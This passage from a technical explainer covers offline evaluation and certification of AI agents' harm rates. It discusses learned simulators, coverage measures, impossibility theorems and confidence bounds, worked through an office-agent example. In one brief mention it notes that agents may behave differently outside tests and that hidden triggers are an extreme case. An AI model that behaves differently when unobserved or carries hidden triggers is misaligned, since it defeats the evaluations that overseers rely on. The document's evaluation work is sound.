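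During the cleaning, ADWM also steers the next observation towards making the new agent's later actions more probable. Liu and colleagues claim that, with a perfect simulator, this recovers the new agent's true trajectories. But their derivation multiplies the logged distribution by the new agent's probabilities without dividing by the old agent's. In the office case, this would turn the old agent's 10% and 90% into 5% and 45%, which rescale to the same 10% and 90%. The new agent chooses its own actions inside ADWM, so the mistake affects only the simulated observations. Still, the next page of a real website depends on what the agent has just done, not on what it is likely to do later, so the steering could make the simulated pages suit the agent too well.

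The experiments covered four standard sets of tasks, which involve answering questions by searching (HotpotQA), doing science exercises in a text world (ScienceWorld), doing household chores in a text world (ALFWorld) and shopping on a mock website (WebShop). The logs contained between 256 and 744 episodes for each case, and the logging agents succeeded in only 3.5% to 12.5% of them. Liu and colleagues made five versions of each new agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They then ran every version in the real environment and compared its true rank with its predicted rank. These are the average rank correlations over six comparisons, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship:

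| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.48 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 |
| Direct method | −0.07 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 |

The low figures for importance sampling are expected because the weights of the logged episodes spanned 16 to 30 powers of ten. One doubly robust estimate of a score between 0 and 1 was around 6 × 10²⁰. But the comparison puts some of the other methods at a disadvantage. The direct method in the table ignores how the new agent acts, and the fitted Q method assumes that the agent always takes the action with the highest fitted value.

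ADWM's 0.82 is also less impressive than it looks. Five of the six comparisons ranked versions of a single agent. The versions usually got worse as their actions became more random, so ranking them by randomness alone would have matched or beaten ADWM in all five, with correlations between 0.90 and 1.00. The sixth comparison pooled two agents with five versions of each, and ADWM's correlation was 0.81.

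The predicted scores themselves were far from the truth:

| Agent | True score | ADWM's estimate | True score, all actions random | ADWM's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, first version | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| ALFWorld, third version | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

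In the fourth row, an agent acting entirely at random never succeeded in 72 real episodes, yet ADWM gave it a score of 0.778. The estimates are probably too high because training used each successful episode five times and the published algorithm scores a simulated episode by the highest prediction at any step. A certifier could not use these figures to support a claim about an agent's rate of success or harm.

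Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rank correlation doesn't measure whether the scores are right. They also give no bound on the total error and didn't test agents from a different model family or agents whose actions fall entirely outside the log. The rankings were unstable in some cases. For the third ALFWorld agent, five runs of the same trained simulator gave correlations of −0.50, 0.90, 1.00, −0.30 and 0.80. The correlation that counts towards the average is also 0.80, but it was calculated after averaging the scores from the five runs.

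An evaluator without real results would struggle to notice a bad simulator. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how well ADWM predicted held-out data and how accurate its evaluations were. When they halved the length of the lists that represent observations, the WebShop ranking was exactly reversed.

### Robots in simulated video

Robotics researchers have tested learned simulators against reality more often. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), they usually give a video model a real starting image and let the robot's policy choose a movement. The model generates the resulting video frames, and the policy uses them to choose its next movement. An automated judge or a person then decides whether the robot in the video completed its task. Quevedo, Liang and Yang found in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) that this method preserved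 the relative ranking of policies, although the model reproduced the arm's movements much better than its interactions with objects.

*PlayWorld* (2026) is close to the off-policy problem. It trained a video model on footage of a single policy playing with objects without supervision, then used the model to evaluate other policies, with 50 simulated trials and 20 real ones for each. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.88. The real rates are uncertain, because 20 trials of a policy that succeeds half the time give a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

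*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a higher figure, 0.983, for six policies compared over the same 90 sessions each. But its video model was given the sequence of actions the policy took in each session. This tests whether the model can predict the consequences of known actions, but avoids the problem that a faulty simulated image can lead the policy to choose a different action.

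Predictions can also correlate highly with real results and still be consistently wrong. If three policies actually succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and a simulator predicts 75%, 85% and 95%, the correlation is 1 even though the simulator predicts only half of each policy's failures. Simulators tend to overestimate success in this way. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both simulators it compared made tasks look easier than they were, in a small test with five real trials per policy and task.

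*DreamTrue* (2026) attributes part of this optimism to video models, which can show the robot holding an object it failed to grasp. For the older models it tested, the fitted relationship between true and predicted success rates implies that a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. After further training, its own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional physics simulator rather than real robots.

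The likely cause is that the training data covers failures poorly. *ProWorld* (2026) notes that successful demonstrations show little about what happens when an action fails, and reports fewer false successes after adding simulated failures to the training data. The judge can also be wrong. *RoboWorld* (2026) includes cases where an automated judge gave top or near-top marks to videos in which the scene had hardly changed.

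These tests support ranking policies similar to those already checked against reality. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Where a policy starts to fail also matters for predicting harm, so *WorldFailBench* (2026) checks whether a simulator reproduces the kinds of failure, the stage at which they happen and the conditions that turn success into failure. If the simulator misses those conditions, an evaluator could certify a robot for objects or positions the robot can't handle.

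## Finding out what the data cannot settle

An estimate from a log can be wrong because of the method or the data. Repeated fitting can diverge even when the log contains the answer and a different calculation would find it. But if the new agent could cause either little harm or a lot and the log could be the same in both cases, no calculation can show which case is true.

### Two worlds with the same log

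Suppose the old office agent always asked before closing an account, while the new agent would close accounts without asking in 5% of requests. Two possible worlds differ only in how often these closures cause harm, which is never in the harmless world and 40% of the time in the harmful one. The new agent's other actions cause harm in 1% of all requests in both worlds, so its total harm rate is 1% in the harmless world and 3% in the harmful one.

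The old agent's log would look the same in both worlds, so any estimator would return the same answer in both. An answer of 1% is two points too low in the harmful world, and an answer of 2% is one point off in each. Any answer is off by at least half the difference between the two true values in at least one of the worlds. This holds for any method of estimation, so a longer log or a larger neural network can't lower this minimum error.

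The evaluator can settle the question only by ruling out one of the worlds. The evaluator did this earlier by assuming how not asking affects the risk. One assumption gave a harm rate of 2.2% for closures made without asking, and another gave 6%. Any assumption about the value function is a claim that some worlds are impossible, and a reader of a certificate can judge whether that claim is plausible. If the evaluator assumes only that these closures go wrong between 0% and 100% of the time, the new agent's overall harm rate differs by five percentage points between the two most extreme worlds. This difference equals the agent's uncovered share, which the next section uses to build intervals.

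Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, turn the argument into a lower bound for single decisions. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the best possible estimator has, in its worst world,

mean squared error ≥ ¼ × the larger of *π*(*B*)² × *p* and *V* / *n*

Here *B* is any set of actions, *π*(*B*) is the probability that the target policy takes one of them, and *p* is the chance that a log of *n* records contains none of them. *V* measures the ordinary noise in the outcomes and is larger for actions the old agent rarely took.

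If the old agent never closes accounts without asking, *p* is 1 and the typical error is at least 2.5 percentage points, half of the five-point gap. If it closes an account without asking once in 10,000 requests, a log of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no example, and the typical error is still at least about 1.5 points. With 100,000 records, the minimum error from missing examples drops to about 0.02 points, and ordinary noise becomes the main source of error.

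The bound is high when there are many possible actions. With a million actions and a log of 1,000 records, the typical error for some target policy is at least about 30 percentage points. A language model can write far more than a million different replies. But the theorem treats actions as unrelated, so the result of one gives no information about another. Sorting replies into "acts" and "asks" avoids the problem by assuming that replies in the same class have the same consequences.

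Some methods come closer than others to the lowest possible error. Li and colleagues prove that averaging the outcomes of each action separately keeps the error within a certain factor of that minimum, where the factor depends on the number of actions. With plain importance weighting, the error can exceed the minimum by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Measures of coverage

Coverage varies in degree, and theorists measure it in several ways. In the formulas below, *d*<sub>*π*</sub> and *d*<sub>*μ*</sub> are the occupancies of the target policy and the log. *φ* is a list of numbers, called features, that describes a situation and action, and Σ is a table of the pairwise products of those numbers, averaged over the log.

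| What the log must cover | Coverage number *C* | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wherever any policy could go | Largest *d*<sub>*ν*</sub>(*s*, *a*) / *d*<sub>*μ*</sub>(*s*, *a*) over all policies *ν* | No policy visits anything more than *C* times as often as the log does |
| Wherever the target policy goes | Largest *d*<sub>*π*</sub>(*s*, *a*) / *d*<sub>*μ*</sub>(*s*, *a*) | The same, for the target policy only |
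| The target policy's average features | *φ*<sub>*π*</sub>ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *φ*<sub>*π*</sub> | The log contains plenty of variation in the direction of the new agent's average features |
| The average features that a model fitted to the log predicts | *m*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *m* | The same, but for a predicted path instead of the true one |

Smaller values are better. The guarantees that use these measures typically bound the error by a multiple of √(*C*/*n*), so doubling *C* doubles the number of records needed for the same bound.

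Covering every policy can be impossible. If an agent makes ten yes-or-no choices and each sequence of choices leads to a different end point, there are 1,024 end points. No log can give all of them more than 1/1,024 of its final steps, so *C* is at least 1,024 however the company collects its data. Covering only the target policy's path is much easier. But Jiang and Xie point out that an evaluator usually can't calculate how well the log covers that path, because it depends on where the world's responses would lead the new agent.

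Feature-based measures can account for situations that never appear in the log. Suppose the old agent takes changes from its queue in pairs, half of them two address changes and half two closures. The new agent would always pair one address change with one closure. The log contains no such pair, so both density ratios in the table are infinite.

Now describe each pair by two features, the number of address changes and the number of closures, and assume that each change adds its own expected harm. In the log, the average square of each feature is 2 (half the pairs have a count of 2, whose square is 4, and the rest have 0), and the average product of the two features is 0. The new agent's features are always 1 and 1. The coverage number is then

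1²/2 + 1²/2 = 1

The log is about as informative as the same number of the new agent's own pairs. If address pairs cause 0.2 harms per hundred and closure pairs cause 4, the prediction for mixed pairs is 2.1 per hundred. If only 1% of the logged pairs were closures, the coverage number would be about 25, and the evaluator would need about 25 times as many records for the same precision. If the log contained no closures, the coverage number would be infinite.

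A log that covers only the average features supports a forecast of only the average outcome. An evaluator could use a log made up entirely of mixed pairs to predict the overall harm rate of an agent that handles address pairs half the time and closure pairs the other half, but not the harm rate for either kind of pair alone.

The example also assumes that the harm from a pair of changes is the sum of the harms from each change. If switching between kinds of change confused the agent, so that mixed pairs caused ten harms per hundred, the log and the coverage number would both stay the same.

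### When covered features are not enough

A correct family of functions and a log that covers its features are all an evaluator needs for single decisions, but they can be insufficient with as few as two decisions.

Suppose the old agent submits changes to a queue. The log shows that 99% of them go through and 1% lapse, but it doesn't record what happens after a change goes through, which is when all the harm occurs. The evaluator models the value function as *w* times a single feature, where *w* is the unknown harm rate of completed changes and the feature is 0.99 for a submission and 1 for a completed change. This model can represent the true value function exactly, and the log covers the feature almost perfectly, with a coverage number of about 1.

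The only relationship that the log can check is that the expected harm at submission equals the harm recorded there, which is zero, plus 99% of the expected harm at completion:

0.99*w* = 0 + 0.99 × *w*

This is true for every *w*, so even an infinitely long log is compatible with a harm rate of 0% and with one of 100%.

Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that some off-policy evaluation problems remain unsolvable even with unlimited data. They consider tasks without a fixed end, in which an outcome *t* steps ahead counts only *γ*ᵗ as much as an immediate one. They scale the features so that the log's coverage of its weakest direction can't exceed 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of features. Problems can be unsolvable when this coverage is *γ*²/*d*, which is only 2% below the best possible when *γ*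 = 0.99. At the best possible coverage, the data do determine the answer, but the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of features.

The queue example lacks Bellman completeness, because one update can take a function outside the family. If the function is the feature multiplied by *w*, the update gives 0.99*w* at submission and the true harm rate at completion. These two values fit the 0.99-to-1 pattern only if *w* was already the true rate.

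*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for families of weighted sums of features, completeness means that a fixed linear rule exactly predicts the average features at the next step from the current features. Without completeness, an evaluator can still fit such a rule to the log, but the rule may describe a path that the new agent would never follow.

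Their measure, feature-dynamics coverage, is last in the table. It starts from the average features at the beginning of an episode, applies the fitted rule repeatedly, and adds up the discounted results to get *m*. It then measures how well the log covers *m*. In the queue example, the fitted rule predicts that the feature keeps its value forever, although the episode ends after the second stage. The sum grows without limit, so the coverage number is infinite, which correctly indicates that the log can't settle the question.

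Feature-dynamics coverage agrees with average-feature coverage when completeness holds, but without completeness it can be much larger, as it is here. Of the four measures, it therefore needs the weakest assumptions about the value function, though it does not always require the least of the log. Amortila and colleagues also give a version that an evaluator can compute entirely from the log, with a guarantee that holds if the value function belongs to the family.

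This guarantee applies to a method that solves for the value function in one calculation instead of by repeated fitting. In the earlier example where repeated fitting diverged, this method gives the correct answer, zero, so the data were adequate and the divergence came from the fitting method.

### Errors that double at every step

The log in the queue example has an obvious gap, because it contains no outcomes from the second stage. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, study a log that has records from every stage and covers every feature as evenly as possible. They also assume that the value function of every policy, not just the target, is a weighted sum of the features. They prove that even under these conditions, some problems require a number of records that grows at least in proportion to (*d*/2)<sup>*H*</sup>,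 where *H* is the horizon.

With eight features and ten decisions, for example, the construction has four ordinary situations and one special situation at each decision, with two possible actions in each. From an ordinary situation, one action leads to the next special situation and the other to the next ordinary situation with the same number. From a special situation, both actions lead to the next special situation. The log contains only ordinary situations, with all actions equally common. The new agent starts in the first special situation, so it only visits special ones.

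Each of the eight combinations of ordinary situation and action has its own feature. In the special situation, the four features for the action that leads to it each equal ½, so its predicted value is half the sum of four ordinary values. Because those four values are equal, the prediction is twice any one of them.

The evaluator works backwards from the end:

1. At the tenth decision, the evaluator estimates the average outcome *r* in the ordinary situations, and infers 2*r* for the special one.
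2. At the ninth decision, an ordinary situation can lead to the special one, so its value is 2*r*. The evaluator infers 4*r* for the special situation at that decision.
3. The value doubles again at every earlier decision, and reaches 1,024*r* at the start.

Any error in *r* doubles along with it. If the estimate of *r* is too high by 0.001, the errors are:

| Decision | Error for ordinary situations | Error for the special situation |
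|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 1.024 |

The new agent's value is 0 in the first world, where *r* = 0, and 1 in the second, where *r* = 1/1,024. The two worlds' logs differ only in how often the final outcome is +1 rather than −1, which is 50% of the time in the first and about 50.05% in the second. Telling them apart takes on the order of a million records, or about a trillion if there are 20 decisions.

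The variance of trajectory weights also grows exponentially, but switching to another estimator can avoid that. The limit here applies to every estimator, because the logs are almost the same. Average-feature coverage doesn't reveal the problem, since it is only 8 at every decision. The stricter density ratio does, because the log never contains a special situation, which makes the ratio infinite. Running the new agent for a single episode would answer the question, because the outcomes in the special situations don't vary and add up to either 0 or 1.

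No policy could have produced the log in this construction. Wang and colleagues prove a similar exponential bound for logs that a policy did produce, under a weaker assumption about the features. In that case, the policy that generated the log is not hard to evaluate, because the log directly shows its value.

The paper also shows when the problem goes away. For each decision *h*, let *C*<sub>*h*</sub> be the largest factor by which one step of the target policy can increase the average square of any combination of features, compared with the log. The paper's bound on the squared error grows with the product of these factors. Over ten decisions, the product is about 2.6 if each factor is 1.1, but 1,024 if each is 2. In practice, an evaluator can estimate the factors from the situations that follow each logged step and the actions the new agent would choose there.

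### Too much of the wrong data

The log in that construction misses every situation the new agent meets, but a log can also be inadequate when it satisfies the strictest measure in the table, as Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In their construction, the log visits everything that any policy could reach, and does so at least one-sixteenth as often as that policy would. The evaluator also knows that the value function is one of only two candidates. Even so, the number of records needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of possible situations, which has no upper limit.

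An office version has a very large number of accounts. The new agent's way of working would lead it only to some of them, and the evaluator doesn't have a list. The log samples all accounts equally, and records what happened to each one as a separate entry:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts the new agent could reach | one-half | one-quarter |
| Share of these that end in harm | 25% | 50% |
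| Share of the others that end in a complaint | 75% | 50% |
| Harm in the whole log | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Complaints in the whole log | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |

The new agent's harm rate is 25% in the first world and 50% in the second, but the totals in the log are the same in both. Other entries list some of the accounts that the new agent's way of working leads to. The evaluator could use those entries only by finding the same accounts among the recorded outcomes, and when there are enough accounts, hardly any appear twice.

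A complaint counts as a third of a harm in the first world and as a full harm in the second. These weights give all accounts the same expected harm within each world, so the value function has just two candidates. The log doesn't record how serious the complaints are, but it can still meet the coverage condition because no policy can reach the accounts that lead to complaints.

This problem is called over-coverage. If the log contained only accounts that the new agent could reach, the evaluator could calculate the harm rate from it. But the log also contains accounts the agent can't reach, and the evaluator doesn't know which ones to exclude.

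Real logs come from real policies, which can't visit unreachable accounts. Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for such logs. It shows that the number of records needed grows either with the number of situations or exponentially with the coverage number or the effective length of the task.

Both theorems also assume that the log consists of separate steps, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether complete episodes would avoid the barrier. In the office version they would, because any logged episodes in which the old agent worked in the new agent's way would show directly whether 25% or 50% ended in harm.

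### Assumptions that restore the guarantees

Each of these theorems has a counterpart, in which an extra assumption makes the number of records manageable again. The assumptions differ in how far an evaluator can test them:

| Assumption | Can the log test it? |
|---|---|
| The true value function belongs to the family (realizability) | Not for situations outside the log |
| Bellman completeness, with covered features | Partly, in logged situations |
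| The numbers *C*<sub>*h*</sub> have a small product, with realizability | The product, yes; realizability, no |
| Feature-dynamics coverage is small, with realizability | The coverage, yes; realizability, no |
| Every situation that could follow a logged step is common in the log, with realizability | Partly, if situations recur |
| The world always responds to an action in the same way, with realizability and coverage of every policy | Partly, by comparing repeated actions |

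Bellman completeness is the most common of these conditions in the theory. According to Jiang and Xie, it holds when a few known features determine the probability of every next situation and the expected outcome. It also holds when situations are sorted into classes whose members all lead to the same outcomes and the same next classes equally often. It fails badly in Foster and colleagues' construction, because updating one world's value function with the other world's responses gives different values for reachable and unreachable accounts. A complete family of functions would therefore need a separate function for every possible list of reachable accounts.

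An evaluator can look for violations by checking whether anything beyond the chosen features helps predict the next features. Finding nothing is some evidence that the chosen features are complete, but only for the kinds of situation in the log and only against the alternatives the evaluator tried.

A direct test is harder because a log usually contains only one continuation of each situation. Chance therefore biases the comparison between a value function and what follows, as it does when an evaluator compares simulators with a log. Jiang and Xie note that two independent continuations from the same situation would remove this bias, but only a simulator can provide them. When an agent works in a software sandbox, the evaluator can save the state of the files, run the next step twice and compare the results, which isn't possible with a real customer.

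The evaluator can also look for situations that the agent enters in the log with no record of what happened next. Completed changes in the queue example and complaints in the accounts example are both such situations. The check is simple when situations recur, but it is little help for an agent whose situation is its whole transcript, because whole transcripts rarely recur.

### Worst cases and real agents

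The two-worlds argument applies to real agents, not only to constructed examples. Whenever a new agent does something the old one never did, the log is compatible with a range of consequences, and evaluators have to judge which of them are credible. For a new tool that issues refunds, most of the range may be credible. The worlds can also differ in how the agent behaves outside the tests. Hidden triggers, which a later section covers, are an extreme case.

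The lower bounds for longer tasks are a weaker guide to what will happen in practice. They show that every method fails on some problem, but the problems are designed to be difficult. In Wang and colleagues' example, values double at each step back in exactly the situations that the log omits. Ordinary office tasks may have nothing like this structure. The theorem shows that good features and a log that covers them aren't enough to justify trusting a forecast for a 50-step task, though it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. The certifier also has to explain why errors don't grow from step to step, and can support the explanation by computing *C*<sub>*h*</sub> or feature-dynamics coverage.

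For language-model agents, the features would probably be embeddings, and nobody knows whether a weighted sum of them gives the true value function. An evaluator who fits a value function to embeddings to predict the result of a long task is subject to this exponential bound. Methods that correct ratings of single replies, such as OTROPE, aren't, because they involve only one decision.

Foster and colleagues' result requires that situations rarely recur, which is normal for agents that read text, and that the log consist of disconnected steps. A company can avoid the second condition by storing complete episodes. This brings back the variance of trajectory weights, but for short tasks that is often the smaller problem.

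Running the new agent in the real environment would easily settle all of these constructed examples. One episode is enough for Wang and colleagues' example. In the accounts example, about 40 episodes would distinguish a harm rate of 25% from one of 50% with 95% reliability, but would cause 10 to 20 harms. A small trial of actions missing from the log can therefore be more informative than millions of further records from the old agent, and the coverage measures can help the evaluator choose those actions. In the queue example, the outcomes of a few hundred completed changes would narrow the forecast more than any number of additional submissions.

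## Putting bounds on the prediction

An estimate of 1.05% for the new office agent can be wrong for three reasons. Another 100,000 requests would have produced a slightly different log. The new agent may do things that the old one never did. And something missing from the log may have influenced both what the old agent did and what happened next. Different remedies reduce each kind of doubt, so a certificate needs a separate allowance for each:

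| Source of doubt | What the evaluator can calculate | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A confidence bound | A longer log |
| Missing coverage | The range between the best and worst results of the missing actions | Trials of those actions, or an assumption about them |
| Unrecorded causes | How far the estimate moves if such causes have a given strength | Recording the causes, or the probability of each action |

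### Bounds for chance

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed a way to attach a confidence level to an off-policy estimate. The evaluator weights each recorded outcome as before, then applies a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far the average of independent numbers is likely to be from its true value. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true harm rate is at most

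estimate + *b* × √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of records and *b* is the largest possible weighted outcome. In the office log, *b* is 5, because a harm that follows an unasked change has a weight of 5. For 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05 and the margin is 5 × √(3.00 / 200,000), or 1.94 percentage points. The upper bound is therefore about 3.0%.

With four decisions per task, the largest weight is 5⁴ = 625. The margin becomes 242 percentage points, so the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Reducing the margin back to 1.94 points would take about 1.6 billion logged tasks.

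Hoeffding's inequality is loose because it uses only the range of the weighted outcomes, even though most of them are zero. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses their measured variance. The largest weight still affects the bound, but its effect shrinks as 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*. In the office example, switching to empirical Bernstein reduces the upper bound from 3.0% to 1.3%.

Thomas and colleagues' method also clips the weighted outcomes, replacing any value above a threshold with the threshold. Clipping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the true one. This suits an evaluator who wants to show that a policy earns at least a certain amount. When the outcome is harm, though, clipping can make the policy look safer than it is, as the earlier cap of 3 did when it cut the estimate to 0.65%. The evaluator can avoid this by putting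 a lower bound on the share of episodes that end safely, because if at least 95% are safe, at most 5% end in harm. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) uses a similar reversal to obtain upper bounds.

These are the 95% upper bounds for a log of 100,000 tasks whose averages and variances match their expected values. The last column counts safe episodes and uses a threshold close to the best one:

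| Decisions per task | True harm rate | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Clipped, counting safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 4.1% | over 100% | 11% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | over 100% | over 100% | 48% |

Clipping doesn't help with short tasks, because counting the many safe episodes adds more variance than clipping removes. When a task takes ten decisions, clipping is the only one of the three that gives an informative bound, though few people would release an agent based on a bound of 48%.

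The gain from clipping can be much larger. Thomas and colleagues used 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps to test the bounds on a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The score had to lie between 0 and 1 and was estimated at 0.191. Weighted outcomes could in theory reach about 2.5 billion, but the largest observed was 316. Hoeffding's lower bound was −5,831,000 and the empirical Bernstein bound was −129,703, while the clipped bound was 0.154. The evaluator must choose the clipping threshold without looking at the records that go into the bound, so Thomas and colleagues chose it from a twentieth of the log and calculated the bound from the rest.

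Another test used a simulated advertising problem with 20 decisions per trajectory, built from a large company's web traffic. The new policy would get 0.086 clicks per tragectory, and the old one got 0.0765. With two million trajectories, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With five million, it was 0.0803.

### Approximate bounds and repeated claims

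According to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use approximations that assume the estimate's error follows a bell curve. In another approximation, the bootstrap, the evaluator draws records at random from the log, with replacement, to build a new log of the same size, then recalculates the estimate. After about 2,000 repetitions, the spread of the results gives the bound. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) cites a finding that bootstrap bounds can need a tenth as much data as concentration inequalities.

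*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compared the methods on a skewed distribution that resembles weighted outcomes, calculating 95% lower bounds using 20 to 2,000 samples, in 100,000 trials. The clipped bound was never wrong, which shows how cautious it is. The bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended, but nothing guarantees this for other distributions. The bell-curve method's lower bounds were too cautious at small sample sizes. The same skew makes upper bounds too low, because a typical sample misses the rare large values that raise the true average.

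In the office example, if the old agent had acted without asking only once in 10,000 requests, a log of 100,000 requests would have the 82% chance mentioned earlier of showing no harm from changes made without asking. Every resampled log would then show none either, and the bootstrap would give an upper bound of about 0.06%, when the new agent's true rate is 1.05%. A bound labelled 95% would therefore be wrong at least 82% of the time. Hoeffding's bound would be about 1,900%, which is correct but too loose to be useful. An evaluator should use the bootstrap only when the log contains many of the harms that carry large weights.

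Any stated confidence also applies to only one claim. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) shows that the chance of at least one error in *k* rounds of testing is at most *kδ*, where *δ* is the error rate allowed in each round. A company that issues a new 95% certificate every month could therefore face up to a 60% chance of issuing a false one within a year. To keep the yearly chance below 5%, it would need 99.6% confidence each time, which raises the Hoeffding bound in the office example from 3.0% to about 3.7%.

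The same problem affects a company that tests 20 agents and certifies the one with the best bound. Thomas and colleagues avoid it by using a fifth of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to test only that candidate. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (2022) tests a policy with bootstrap bounds after each training step to judge when it is ready for use. Someone who released a policy the first time it passed would need to account for all the earlier tests.

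### Bad tails and the next case

A harm rate counts a $5 loss and a $50,000 loss as one harm each. An average loss has the opposite problem, since $10 per request could mean $10 from every customer or $10,000 from one in a thousand. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, bound the whole distribution of outcomes instead. For any amount *x*, they estimate the share of the target policy's episodes with an outcome of at most *x*:

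*F*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × sum of the weights of all records with an outcome of at most *x*

The evaluator calculates a confidence interval for the share of outcomes at or below *x*, does this for several values of *x*, and divides the allowed chance of error among the intervals. Because the share never falls as *x* rises, the intervals also limit it at the values in between. Together they form a band that contains the entire true distribution with the stated confidence. To bound another quantity, such as the median or the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, the evaluator finds the distribution within the band that gives that quantity its worst value.

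Suppose one in ten of the office agent's harms costs a customer more than $1,000. The new agent would cause such a loss in 0.105% of requests, and the empirical Bernstein upper bound on that share is 0.21%. Bounding the shares for four different amounts at once raises the bound only to 0.24%. The average of the worst 1% is harder to bound. If no loss can exceed $50,000, the single bound at $1,000 is consistent with 0.21% of requests causing the full $50,000 loss, and the average loss in the worst 1% could be about $11,000. The evaluator could lower that average by also bounding the shares for amounts between $1,000 and $50,000. In experiments that included a simulator of diabetes treatment, Chandak and colleagues found that bounds on tail averages needed more data than bounds on the median.

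The band can also allow for a change in customers. If the evaluator assumes the distribution of outcomes will shift by at most half a percentage point at any amount, widening the band by half a point keeps the guarantee. These bounds still require coverage and known action probabilities, and the variance grows exponentially with the horizon.

A customer may care less about these averages than about what will happen to the next request. Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, give a limit that the next loss will stay below with a chosen probability, for tasks with one decision:

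1. Split the log at random into two parts.
2. Use one part to find a weight that the next case is unlikely to exceed.
3. Reweight the losses in the other part, and add one imaginary record with the weight from step 2 and the worst possible loss.
4. Report the smallest loss for which the reweighted share of records at or below it reaches the required level. That level is slightly above the chosen probability, to allow for an error in step 2.

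The guarantee holds for a log of any size. With a small log, the imaginary record counts for more and the limit is higher.

Ek and colleagues applied the method to a health survey of 1,107 people to predict blood mercury under two diets. For women who ate more than 12 servings of seafood a month, the expected level was about 3.3 micrograms per litre, below the guidance value of 8 for women of child-bearing age. But even if the data recorded every relevant cause, the method could certify only that at least about 80% of women on this diet would stay below 8. For a diet with at most one serving a month, the figure was about 95%.

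Like a harm rate, a next-case guarantee holds only on average across all customers, so it can fail most of the time for a small group. Across 100,000 requests, about 5,000 losses could exceed a 95% limit.

### The range that missing actions leave

All these bounds assume coverage. Suppose the old agent never changed an account holding more than $10,000 without asking, while the new agent would do so in 3% of all requests. The new agent would also change smaller accounts without asking in 47% of requests and ask first in the remaining 50%. The cases that the log covers contribute 0.47 × 2% + 0.50 × 0.1% = 0.99%, or about 1.0%.

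The log contains nothing about the other 3%. If none of those changes cause harm, the total is 1.0%, and if all of them do, it is 4.0%. These are Manski bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski, who published the approach in 1990. They require only that the outcome have a known minimum and maximum. The range is as wide as the uncovered share, three percentage points, and adding more logs without those changes won't narrow it, because the two-worlds argument applies to those logs too.

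Counting safe episodes makes this allowance automatically. The log has no safe, unrequested changes to large accounts, so the method in effect treats all unrequested changes to those accounts as harmful. Thomas and colleagues prove more generally that a lower bound on a policy's value stays valid when the log lacks some of the actions the policy would take. An evaluator who reweights the harms directly lacks this protection and would report about 1.0%.

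The range widens quickly as tasks get longer. If each decision has an independent 3% chance of being uncovered, 26% of ten-decision tasks and 78% of 50-decision tasks include at least one uncovered decision. The evaluator would have to allow for harm in all of those tasks.

An action that the old agent took very rarely can loosen a bound more than one it never took. If the old agent had made unasked changes to large accounts in one request out of 100,000, those records would have weights of about 3,000, and Hoeffding's margin would exceed 1,000 percentage points. Setting those few records aside and treating the action as uncovered adds only three points to the bound. The evaluator should make this choice before seeing the outcomes.

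### Narrowing the range with smoothness

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow Manski bounds by assuming that similar situations have similar expected outcomes. Formally, the expected outcome changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between two situations. For an uncovered situation, the highest possible risk is then the smallest value of

risk in a covered situation + *L* × distance to it

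over all the covered situations, and never more than 100%. The lowest possible risk follows in the same way, by subtracting. Khan and colleagues show that these limits are the tightest that the assumption allows.

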